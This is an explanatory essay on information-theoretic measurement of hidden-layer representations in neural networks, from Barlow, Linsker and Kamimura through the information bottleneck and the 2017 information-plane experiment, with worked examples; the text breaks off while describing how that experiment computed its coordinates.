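# Information-theoretic measurement of neural network representations before mechanistic interpretability

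## What it means to measure information in a hidden layer

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, is a list of numbers. Each layer consists of units (also called neurons). A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The vector of all activations in a layer is that layer's representation of the input, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent. A program compares the network's output with the correct labels on a small batch of examples, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error (back-propagation),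 and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The designer chooses the labels and the training procedure but not what the hidden layers come to represent, which researchers have tried to measure since the late 1980s.

The measurements come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. They describe how much someone could know about the input from a layer's activations alone, or about some property of the input, such as whether a photograph shows a lion. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the mechanism by which the network turns its input into its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as one that supports its explanations by intervening on the network's internals.

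### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

After training, an ordinary network is deterministic, so the same photograph always produces the same activations. The randomness that information theory needs comes from the choice of input. If we draw an input X at random from some collection, its label Y and the activations T of a given layer vary with the draw, so all three are random variables. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, give as their first insight that the whole layer can be treated as the single variable T, whatever its individual units encode.

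The entropy of a random variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

An outcome of probability p counts for log₂(1/p) bits, few if it is common and many if it is rare, and the formula averages over outcomes. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A choice among 4,096 equally likely patterns has 12 bits, because twelve yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the field, always pin the pattern down. A variable that never varies has 0 bits. (Papers that use the natural logarithm count in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.)

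Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about one variable that remains, on average, for someone who knows another:

H(Y|T) = Σ p(t) H(Y|T = t)

Each term on the right is the ordinary entropy of the label among just those inputs that produce the activations t, and p(t) is how often those activations occur. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information,

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T),

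which is how many bits the layer removes from the uncertainty about the label. It comes out the same with T and Y exchanged, it is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either one.

The information a unit carries about a label is not proportional to its accuracy. A unit that outputs 0 or 1 and matches a fair binary label on 99% of inputs, with its errors split evenly between the two values, leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the label. It therefore carries 0.919 bits of information about it. If the unit matched the label on only 50% of inputs, it would carry no information, because its output would be independent of the label.

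The last definition is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits of surprise for someone who expects q when the outcomes follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Swapping p and q can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is a special case because I(X;T) is the divergence of the joint distribution p(x,t) from the product p(x)p(t), which is what the joint distribution would be if the layer T were independent of the input X.

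### A network small enough to count by hand

In one example, a network's input is two bits, with all four combinations equally likely, and the label is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The hidden layer has two units, each of which outputs 0 or 1. One computes OR (1 if at least one bit is 1) and the other computes AND (1 only if both are). An output unit can produce the label by switching on exactly when OR is 1 and AND is 0.

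| Input X | OR unit | AND unit | Label Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The input has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of entropy. The layer takes only three values, because 01 and 10 produce the same activations. That shared pattern turns up half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, so

H(T) = ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 2 = 1.5 bits.

The input determines the activations, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T), which is 1.5 bits. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes that this equality holds for any deterministic network. Calculating I(X;T) as H(X) − H(X|T) gives the same answer. The pattern "OR on, AND off" occurs half the time and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because the input could be 01 or 10. H(X|T) is therefore 0.5 bits, and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

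As for the label, it is 1 on two of the four inputs and has 1 bit of entropy. Each of the three patterns goes with a single label, so H(Y|T) is zero and I(T;Y) is the full 1 bit. The layer has dropped half a bit about the input, and that half bit was of no use for the task. It would matter for another one. If the property of interest were the first input bit, the layer would leave 1 bit of doubt on half the inputs and would carry only 0.5 bits about it. (These figures are for both units read together by an ideal reader; what each unit carries alone, and what a simpler reader could extract, are separate calculations.)

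### A lower bound from any predictor

Counting works here because the whole distribution fits in four rows. In a network of realistic size nobody has p(y|t), the true probability of each label given the activations. What one can do is train a second model q that takes the activations and outputs a probability for every label, and score it by its cross-entropy, the average surprise at the correct label:

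CE(q) = −E[log₂ q(y|t)]

Most classifiers train on this same quantity. To see how it relates to the conditional entropy, multiply and divide by p(y|t) inside the logarithm. The expression then splits into two parts:

CE(q) = H(Y|T) + E[D(p(·|t) ‖ q(·|t))]

The second part is a divergence and cannot be negative. The cross-entropy of any predictor is therefore at least H(Y|T), and it follows that

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − CE(q).

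*The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov) used this bound for noisy communication channels, where q is the decoder at the receiving end. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derived it for language models, where q is a probe, a classifier trained on a frozen network's activations to predict a chosen property.

On the OR/AND layer, a predictor that always gives 90% to the correct label has a cross-entropy of 0.152 bits and certifies 0.848 bits of information. The true figure is 1, and the missing 0.152 bits are the divergence between the predictor and the truth. A predictor that answers fifty-fifty every time certifies 0 bits. One that puts 90% on the wrong label has a cross-entropy of 3.32 bits and certifies −2.32, which is a valid lower bound and a useless one. (Barber and Agakov left a few negative values of this kind out of one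 of their plots.)

A high estimate shows that the layer contains the information, but a low one could mean either that the layer lacks it or that the predictor is bad. Comparing estimates is also unreliable, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference. Pimentel and colleagues point out that subtracting the estimate for a processed version of a representation from the estimate for the original can give a negative result, although the true difference is never negative.

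The bound also applies to the average cross-entropy over the true distribution, not over the predictor's training examples. A large enough predictor can memorise those examples and reach a cross-entropy near zero on them no matter what the layer holds. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) therefore measures the loss on test data, and uses equally likely classes so that H(Y) is known exactly. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies the same method when the property to be predicted is a list of objects. It trains a probe for each object, with the preceding objects as extra input, and adds up the cross-entropies. They can be added because the uncertainty about two objects equals the uncertainty about the first plus the uncertainty about the second once the first is known. The quality of the estimate depends on the probes, which need to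 have converged and, most importantly, to come from a suitable family of models.

### Why no layer can add information

Each layer computes its activations from the layer before it and from nothing else. Someone who already knows the activations of layer 1 can therefore learn nothing further about layer 2 by looking at the input. A sequence of variables with this property is a Markov chain:

Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Ŷ

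Here Ŷ is the network's output. The true label stands at the far left because, when the trained network runs, the label can affect the activations only by way of the input. (Where some connections skip layers, the chain still holds if one counts the values they carry as part of each layer they pass.)

For any such chain the data processing inequality holds: processing a variable cannot add information about anything else. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) contains a proof that takes only a few lines. The information that two successive layers jointly carry about the label splits in two ways, depending on which layer one counts first:

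I(Y;T₁) + I(Y;T₂|T₁) = I(Y;T₂) + I(Y;T₁|T₂)

The second term on the left is what layer 2 adds for someone who already knows layer 1, and in a Markov chain that is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Hence I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂), with equality only when layer 2 keeps everything in layer 1 that bears on the label. Applied all along the network, the inequality gives two descending series:

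I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

In the XOR network, information about the input falls from 2 bits at the input to 1.5 bits in the hidden layer and 1 bit at the output, while information about the label stays at 1 bit throughout. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) explains that a layer always has at least as much information about the input as about the label.

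In a deterministic network, later layers are functions of earlier ones, so a system that reads several layers at once gets no more information than it would from the earliest of them alone. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) proves this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) asked how much information about the label a network gains at each layer and answered "technically, none". If the input is a photograph of the savannah and the label is whether it contains a lion, no hidden layer contains more information about the lion than the raw pixels. The answer is easier to read from the last layer than from the pixels, but mutual information does not reflect this difference because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power.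 As *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) notes, the complexity of the relation between a representation and a property has no direct effect on the conditional entropy.

### Re-coding, and layers that lose nothing

The same indifference shows up when somebody re-codes a layer. Let ψ be any transformation with an inverse. Going from T to ψ(T) is a processing step and cannot add information; going back from ψ(T) to T is also a processing step and cannot add any either. The two must therefore carry the same amount:

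I(ψ(T);Y) = I(T;Y)

Multiplying every activation by 1,000, rotating the layer's axes, or scrambling the vector with a cipher whose key is known doesn't change the number of bits of mutual information. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) list this as an advantage of mutual information, along with its meaningful unit. Two networks that differ only in how they encode the same distinctions get the same score, which is useful when comparing networks of different designs.

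Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concede that the invariance has a "high cost". Randomly shuffling the input patterns among themselves can turn a simple labeling rule into a table with no visible order, which is hard to learn and compute, yet the mutual information stays the same. They addressed this by adding a little noise, which makes the probability of a label depend on how close an input is to the boundary between the classes, and therefore on the geometry of the inputs.

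The cost is greatest when a layer is one-to-one. The half bit in the XOR example went missing because two inputs landed on the same activations. If no two inputs ever do, then H(X|T) is zero and the layer keeps all H(X) bits about the input. For a finite set of inputs and units such as tanh, whose output strictly rises with the incoming sum, nearly every choice of weights has this property. Two different inputs x and x′ can collide in the first layer only if the weight matrix W sends their difference to exactly zero, W(x − x′) = 0, and weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy such an equation with probability zero. A set of 4,096 patterns has about 8.4 million pairs, and 8.4 million times zero is still zero. Tanh then keeps distinct sums distinct, and the argument repeats at the next layer. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that I(X;T) in such a network is a constant: 12 bits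 for those 4,096 patterns, in every layer, before training and after it. (For continuous inputs it is infinite.)

A non-invertible layer can still preserve all the information about a finite set of inputs. Flattening a plane onto a line is not invertible, yet a few thousand dots scattered on the plane will almost always land on different points of the line. Similarly, a narrow layer can keep apart everything that a wide one did, through very small differences between activations. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) reasonably assumes that most layers are non-invertible, but its conclusion that information probably shrinks strictly from each layer to the next does not follow for a finite set of inputs. Inputs really collide only when units map a whole range of sums to one value. The step-like OR and AND units do that, and so do the widely used ReLU units, which output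 zero for every negative sum. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) treats both as a separate case for this reason.

Large language models turn out to be lossless. Pimentel and colleagues had assumed this for BERT, a language model from 2018, and inferred that its representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) then proved that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, different prompts almost surely produce different internal states. The theorem does not cover BERT, which has a different design. The distance between two prompts' internal states is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The proof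 rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent steps do not move them into it.

Experiments are consistent with this. In about five billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts, no two prompts had the same state at the last token (a token is a word or part of one). The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a collision was one millionth. Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed prompts from hidden states. Given the states at all positions of one layer, their algorithm tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then repeats this for each later position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds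 on average. If X is the prompt and T is the states at all positions of a layer, then I(X;T) is the same at every layer of such a model, and a measurement that falls with depth must reflect something other than I(X;T).

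## Hidden units and information theory, 1987 to 1999

Information theory reached neural networks through neuroscience. Neurons signal with brief, identical electrical pulses called spikes. Between a sense organ and the cortex, the signals pass through relays, where neurons combine them and send new spikes onward. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, asked what these relays are for. He gave the most space to the answer that they recode the message to reduce its redundancy (the share of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused) while losing little information.

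Barlow treated nerve fibres as noiseless and binary: in any short interval a fibre either carries a spike or does not. An economical code then gives the commonest input the output with no spikes, and the rarest input the output with the most. His smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose, for illustration, that B seldom fires without A:

| Input spikes | Share of intervals | Output spikes |
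|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | none |
| A only | 10% | X |
| A and B | 9% | Y |
| B only | 1% | X and Y |

Fibre Y repeats B, and fibre X fires when exactly one of A and B fires, which is the exclusive-or again. Every input has its own output, so the code loses no information, yet the average number of spikes per interval drops from 0.29 to 0.21. Fibre X can't be described adequately by its response to either input alone, and Barlow expected real neurons to stand for similarly complicated features. He speculated that activity in a few neurons, or in one, might represent a whole scene. The sparse autoencoders that researchers now apply to language models use a later form of this idea. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* he later judged that he had overemphasized compression but had been right about the importance of redundancy.

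### Bits per spike

A real neuron responds to the same stimulus with a slightly different train of spikes each time, so an estimate of the information the spikes carry about the stimulus must leave out the variation that the stimulus does not explain. Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, did this for H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. They showed an immobilised fly a pattern of vertical stripes that moved left and right at random, divided the recording into 3-millisecond intervals, and treated each run of intervals, with or without spikes, as a word.

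They then used the identity I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), with the stimulus as X and the words as T. The entropy of all the words in a long recording gave the first term, 157 bits per second. For the second term, they showed the same movie many times and computed the entropy of the words that occurred at the same moment in the movie. The difference was 78 bits per second, or about 1.8 bits per spike, so the neuron used roughly half of its spike train's capacity.

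The main difficulty was collecting enough data. At 40 spikes per second, a 100-millisecond stretch has about 200,000 plausible words, and an experimenter would need more than three hours of recording to see each one once. Strong and colleagues therefore measured shorter words, checked how the estimate changed with the amount of data, and extrapolated.

Their method needs no assumption about which features of the stimulus the neuron encodes, but it also does not identify those features. A rate of 78 bits per second could come from a neuron that tracks speed or one that tracks brightness. Victor (2006), in *Information-theoretic analysis of neural activity*, notes more generally that Shannon's theory provides an index of how faithful a neural representation is and is not meant to describe its nature.

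### Infomax: information as a training goal

Ralph Linsker of IBM simulated layered networks under a Hebb-type rule, which strengthens a connection when the cells at its two ends tend to be active together. Without supervision, the networks developed cells that responded to contrast and to the orientation of edges, and Linsker asked whether the rule was optimising something. For a single linear cell, a suitable version of the rule maximises the variance of the output. Under certain conditions, such a cell also preserves as much information about its input as any linear cell can. In 1987, *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* generalised this into a principle for whole layers, now known as infomax. A layer should use the mapping, among those the hardware allows, whose output carries the most information about the input in the presence of noise.

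Without noise, all the mappings that keep the inputs distinct would be equally good under the principle. With noise, the layer loses any difference between inputs that is smaller than the noise, so how good a mapping is depends on which differences it enlarges. Linsker illustrated this with inputs as points on a plane, divided into regions that each produce one output. H(T) is largest when all outputs are equally frequent. H(T|X) is smallest when few points lie close enough to a border for noise to carry them across it. The best regions are therefore equally probable and compact, so common kinds of input are divided more finely than rare ones. Linsker (1990), in *Perceptual Neural Organization*, notes that for discrete signals without noise, infomax would lead back to Barlow's kind of redundancy reduction.

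The linear case has an explicit solution, which Linsker, in *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, worked out in 1988. Each output cell adds up its inputs with certain weights, and Gaussian noise of variance B enters the sum. If the cells sit in a ring and all use the same pattern of weights relative to their own position, the information splits into separate terms for each spatial frequency k, from coarse variation across the ring to fine:

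I(X;T) = ½ Σ ln(1 + λₖzₖ/B)

Here λₖ is the strength of frequency k in the input and zₖ is the squared gain that the weights give it. Larger weights would always drown out the noise, so Linsker fixed the sum of each cell's squared weights at 1, which fixes the total of the zₖ. The best division of that total is

zₖ = max(w − B/λₖ, 0),

with the constant w set so that the total comes out right. Information theorists call this water-filling. B/λₖ is the height of the ground at frequency k, w is the water level, and zₖ is the depth of the water. In one example with 64 cells and B = 1, the level stands at about 5.5. The ground is at 0.09 for the coarsest frequency and at 6.6 for the seventh, which stays dry. Only 13 of the 64 frequencies receive any gain, and the cells ignore the finer detail because noise would swamp it.

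This solution fixes the gain at each frequency but not how the frequencies line up, so weight patterns of very different shapes carry equal information. To narrow them down, Linsker made long connections noisier than short ones, mimicking the short reach of many biological connections, and searched numerically for the best weights. The result was a centre-surround cell, with positive weights for the nearest inputs and weaker negative weights on either side. The same pattern with all signs reversed is equally good. The retinas of cats and monkeys contain centre-surround cells. When Linsker also limited the range of the output, the negative weights became more negative. Neighbouring inputs tend to be alike, and subtracting the surrounding inputs dampens the response to changes in overall brightness, which would otherwise take up much of the limited range.

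The shape follows from infomax combined with particular assumptions about wiring and noise. Linsker wrote in his 1990 review that finding a workable learning rule does not mean that nature uses infomax.

Strong and colleagues measured mutual information in a fly neuron whose wiring they had not set, so the 78 bits per second are a finding about that neuron. Linsker, however, chose his networks' weights to make mutual information large. A high value in those networks confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is not evidence that networks trained for other purposes preserve information.

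Becker and Hinton, in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), also used information as a goal, but only information of a certain kind. Two small networks looked at neighbouring patches of a stereogram, a pair of dot images that differ slightly, as the views of the two eyes do. Training made their outputs a and b agree. Minimising the squared difference between them usually fails, because both networks can settle on the same constant. Becker and Hinton instead maximised

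½ log [V(a + b) / V(a − b)],

where V is the variance over the training examples. If a and b are copies of one Gaussian signal with independent Gaussian noise, this equals the mutual information between the signal and the average of the two outputs. Depth was the only property that the neighbouring patches shared, and the networks learned to extract it without ever receiving a depth label. As Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, point out, the procedure ignores whatever is not coherent across space, whereas infomax tries to keep as much as possible. The information bottleneck of 1999 would make the choice of which information to keep explicit.

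Information measures can also be used to train hidden layers. Back-propagation evaluates hidden units only indirectly, through their effect on the output. In *Image processing with optimum neural networks*, Bichsel (1989) developed an information-theoretic score for any group of hidden units, which made it possible to train a network one layer at a time. The title of the companion article, *Minimum class entropy: A maximum information approach to layered networks* (Bichsel and Seitz, 1989), describes the same objective in two ways, because lowering H(Y|T) raises I(T;Y).

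### Kamimura's readable units

Ryotaro Kamimura of Tokai University in Japan wanted hidden units that a person could interpret. Ordinary training spreads the work over many units, and Kamimura (1993), in *Principal Hidden Unit Analysis*, used entropy to concentrate it in a few. For a given input he divided each hidden unit's activation vᵢ by the sum over the layer and treated the results as probabilities:

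pᵢ = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This entropy is highest when all units are equally active and zero when only one is active. Kamimura added it as a penalty during training, so each update of the weights into the hidden layer reduced both the entropy and the error. Strong negative connections developed and switched most units off.

His method has four steps. He first trains the network with the penalty, raising its strength until the entropy is close to its minimum. He then calculates each hidden unit's R-index, its average activation over all input patterns, and selects the units above a threshold as "principal" units. Next he runs the network with only those units and checks its errors. Finally he interprets what these units do.

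| Task | Hidden units | Principal units with the penalty | Units for zero error with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule plus exception | 8 | 1 (15 of 16 patterns correct) | – |
| Symmetry | 8 | 2 (no errors) | 6 |
| Autoencoder | 35 | 3 (no errors) | 16 |

In the first task, the rule is that the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on. As an exception, it should also be on when all four inputs are off. The single principal unit implements the rule but misses the exception. It is easy to interpret partly because it computes a simpler function than the task requires.

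The symmetry task is to tell whether a string of eight bits reads the same in both directions. Researchers already knew a solution with two hidden units, and Kamimura's two hidden units had essentially the same form. Weights at mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so their contributions cancelled when the string was symmetrical.

An autoencoder is a network that must reproduce its input as its output, in this case the letters B to G. A choice among six letters takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and three on-off units can hold 3 bits, so the three principal units are close to the minimum number of on-off units needed.

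In the third step, Kamimura removed the other units and the network still worked, which proves that the principal units were sufficient. The R-index alone would not prove this, because it only describes how active a unit is. A unit that is fully on for every input has the highest possible R-index but carries no information. Kamimura also compared the index with relevance, an earlier measure of how much the error grows when a unit is deleted, and found a correlation of 0.99 on the symmetry task. That supports using the R-index in place of relevance for a small network that he had already trained to keep idle units silent.

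Kamimura's entropy also differs from the entropy of a representation. He computed it across the units for each input and then averaged over inputs, whereas the entropy H(T) of the previous section is computed across inputs. Suppose a layer has four units and receives four equally likely inputs. If the same single unit fires for every input, Kamimura's entropy is zero and the layer carries no information about the input. If a different single unit fires for each input, his entropy is still zero, but the layer carries 2 bits. The penalty measures how concentrated the activity is, and only the error term in the training favours the second arrangement.

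### Collective and individual information

The 1993 method turned units off through strong connections, which made the network harder to interpret. In *Unification of Information Maximization and Minimization* (1996), Kamimura tried to get both few active units and weak connections by separating two quantities. Collective information is measured for the whole hidden layer. With M hidden units, it equals log M minus the entropy from his earlier paper, averaged over inputs. Individual information is measured for a single connection from an input to a hidden unit. It is zero when the weight is zero and approaches 1 bit as the weight grows, so minimising it works much like weight decay, the common practice of shrinking weights during training. Training maximised collective information and minimised individual information. An "information controller" sent each hidden unit a separate signal that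 could turn it off independently of its input connections.

Collective information has the form of a mutual information, H(T) − H(T|X), with T now standing for which unit is active. Kamimura did not measure the first term but set it to log M, assuming that all M units are equally likely to be active before learning. That assumption is far from true once the method succeeds. In his experiment on dividing the strings of an artificial language into syllables, collective information reached 94% of its maximum, or about 3.1 bits for ten units. But eight of the ten units were practically silent, and a choice between the remaining two can carry at most 1 bit.

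The networks generalised somewhat better. After 200 training patterns the average error rate on new strings was 5.2%, against 8.7% with ordinary training and 6.4% with weight elimination, a related method that removes superfluous weights. With 300 patterns the figures were 0.8%, 2.4% and 0.9%. The advantage over ordinary training is clear in both cases, but the advantage over weight elimination is smaller than the spread between runs, and the averages cover only seven of the ten runs. A longer article, *Information Controller to Maximize and Minimize Information* (Kamimura, 1997), extended the method to a second rule of artificial languages and again reported that the internal representations were easy to interpret.

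All the interpretation was manual. In the syllable network, Kamimura examined the two active units and concluded that one dealt with the rules and the other with an exceptional case. For the autoencoder, he built networks from the principal units and looked at which letters they produced. One unit tended to produce B, even when the input was D or F. Another dealt with C and G, and the third with E and F.

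The calculation reduced the number of units a person had to inspect from 35 to three, but it could not have supplied these descriptions. Entropy depends only on how activity is distributed. If someone exchanged the letters C and E throughout the data but left the activations unchanged, every entropy and R-index would stay the same, while the correct description of the units would change.

That was enough for networks of this size, because Kamimura could go through the inputs one by one and, for the symmetry task, compare the network with a known solution. A network with thousands of active units would have too many to inspect, and the tasks did not show whether the penalty could reduce such a network to a handful without damage. The readable networks also did not explain those produced by standard training. The symmetry network needed six units after standard training, which Kamimura did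 not interpret, and they may have divided the work quite differently from the two that remained active under the penalty. Kamimura's later paper *Supposed Maximum Mutual Information* went further in the same direction, collapsing multi-layer networks into networks with no hidden layers and interpreting the remaining connection weights.

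## The information bottleneck and the information plane, 1999 to 2017

Infomax treats every bit of information about the input as equally worth keeping. Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wanted a principle that does not. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), he started from speech recognition in the 1980s and asked how to separate the words from accent, mumbling and intonation. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave but keeps everything that someone who only wants the words needs.

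Rate-distortion theory already described how far one can compress a signal when some loss is acceptable. It requires a distortion function, which measures how bad it is to replace one signal with another, and the choice of function determines which features survive. For speech, nobody knows the right function. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) replaced the distortion function with a second variable, Y, and defined the relevant information in a signal X as the information X provides about Y. For speech, Y could be the transcript if the purpose is to recognise words, or the speaker's identity if the purpose is to tell speakers apart.

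Tishby, Pereira and Bialek derived the information bottleneck method by modifying rate-distortion theory. Tishby's later papers derive the same formula from sufficient statistics, which is easier to follow.

### From sufficient statistics to a trade-off

A summary T of the input X is a sufficient statistic for the label Y if it keeps all the information X contains about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). In the XOR network described earlier, the raw input, the hidden layer and the XOR bit are all sufficient, though they carry 2, 1.5 and 1 bits about the input, respectively.

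A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. By the data processing inequality, it then has no more information about the input than any of the others, so finding it is a constrained minimisation:

minimise I(X;T) subject to I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)

In the example the answer is the XOR bit.

The trouble starts with noisy labels. A minimal sufficient statistic merges two inputs only if they have exactly the same label probabilities. Take four equally likely inputs whose labels are 1 with probability 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. No two match, so the minimal sufficient statistic keeps all four apart, although treating the first two alike and the last two alike would do hardly any harm:

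| Groups | Bits about the input | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|
| all four separate | 2 | 0.405 |
| first two together, last two together | 1 | 0.390 |
| all four together | 0 | 0 |

The information bottleneck relaxes the problem in two ways. T may fall short of the full I(X;Y), and the mapping from X to T may be random, given by a probability p(t|x) called the encoder. One then looks for the encoder with the smallest I(X;T) among those that keep I(T;Y) above some threshold. The usual way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into the quantity to be minimised:

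I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The number β sets how many bits about the input one will keep for the sake of one more bit about the label. Of the three groupings in the table, a single group is best while β is below about 2.6, two groups are best from there up to about 70, and only above 70 is it worth keeping all four inputs apart, because the second bit about the input buys only 0.014 bits about the label. At β = 0 everything goes into one group, and as β grows without limit the representation becomes arbitrarily detailed. (Below β = 1 there is never anything worth keeping, since a bit about the label always costs at least a bit about the input.)

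*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* points out that Witsenhausen and Wyner had posed essentially this problem in 1975, as a tool for answering a different question.

### Three equations and a curve

Tishby and colleagues showed that the best encoder must satisfy three equations at once:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)))

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

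p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the divergence D is in nats. By the top equation, an input x goes most readily to the group t whose label probabilities resemble its own, and a larger β makes the assignment stricter. The other two equations give the size of each group, which follows from the inputs assigned to it, and the group's label probabilities, which are the average over those inputs. The divergence therefore acts as the distortion function, which rate-distortion theory had left the user to choose but which here follows from the derivation.

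Each equation depends on the results of the others, so they are solved iteratively. In the example with four inputs, we start with two groups whose labels are 1 with probability 85% and 15%, and set β = 3. The top equation then assigns the 90% input to the first group with probability 98.5% and the 80% input with probability 95.8%. The first group now also includes small shares of the other two inputs, so its label probability drops from 85% to 83%, and the next round uses this new value. Tishby and colleagues proved that the procedure converges, though different starting points may lead to different solutions. It also requires the complete joint distribution p(x,y), which nobody has for photographs or speech.

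Solving the problem for every β and plotting I(T;Y) against I(X;T) gives a rising curve with slope 1/β. No representation can lie above it. The curve depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so one can use it to judge any network trained on that task. At certain critical values of β, one group in the solution splits into two. The 1999 paper already called the space of this plot the "information plane".

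### Layers as points in the plane

For fifteen years the method's applications were mostly outside neural networks, such as clustering words by meaning and sorting documents. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) then proposed placing every layer of a network in the information plane. Each layer has one value of I(X;T) and one of I(T;Y), so it is a point in the plane, and the network's layers form a path. The data processing inequality means that this path can only go down and to the left from the input to the output.

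A point's distance from the curve then indicates how efficient the layer is. Unlike ordinary error measures, which apply only to the output, this one also applies to each hidden layer. Tishby and Zaslavsky also conjectured that successive layers should match the optimum for smaller and smaller β, and that the best positions for layers should lie just after the critical values where groups split. The path in their plot is hypothetical, and they saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms would reach the optimum.

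Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that keeping few bits about the input is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs outside the training set. An earlier theorem by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby bounds how far the label information measured on n training examples can differ from its true value. The bound is proportional to K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels and K is the number of values the representation can take. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;T). On that reading, each additional bit about the input doubles the possible error, and offsetting this requires four times as many examples.

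The word "necessary" is too strong for this argument. With two labels and 3,500 examples, and ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound exceeds 1 bit once the layer keeps about 5 bits of information on the input. A binary label has at most 1 bit, so the bound then rules nothing out. The theorem gives no guarantee for a network whose layers keep 12 bits, but the network may still generalise.

### The experiment of 2017

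To measure what the 2015 paper had only sketched, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby built a task whose whole distribution they knew. The input is 12 binary numbers, which stand for points spread over a sphere, so there are 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label depends on a property of the pattern that stays the same when the sphere is rotated. Under rotation, the patterns fall into 64 families, and the family is a minimal sufficient statistic for the label. Identifying the family takes at most 6 bits, compared with 12 for the full pattern.

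A steep S-shaped function of the property gives the probability that the label is 1, and a threshold makes the two labels about equally common. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021), a doctoral thesis that contains a revised version of the paper, gives I(X;Y) as about 0.99 bits, so the pattern almost completely determines the label.

The small remainder matters for the theory. One of their reasons for wanting noise, mentioned earlier, is that without it mutual information does not distinguish a simple labelling rule from a scrambled one. Another is that the curve bends only when the labels are noisy, which allows different layers to correspond to different values of β. If the input fixes the label completely, as in the XOR example, each bit about the input can provide a whole bit about the label until the label is fully known. The curve is then a straight line that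 ends in a corner, and every β above 1 picks that corner.

The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, of width 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2, with tanh units in the hidden layers. Quanta Magazine reports 282 connections, which fits widths of 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1, so the sizes probably varied a little. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with no explicit penalty for complexity. They did this 50 times, each with new random initial weights and a new random choice of training patterns, usually 85% of the total.

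### Computing the two coordinates

At a given moment in training, the calculation for one layer goes as follows.

1. Hold the weights fixed and run all 4,096 patterns through the network, including those outside the training set.
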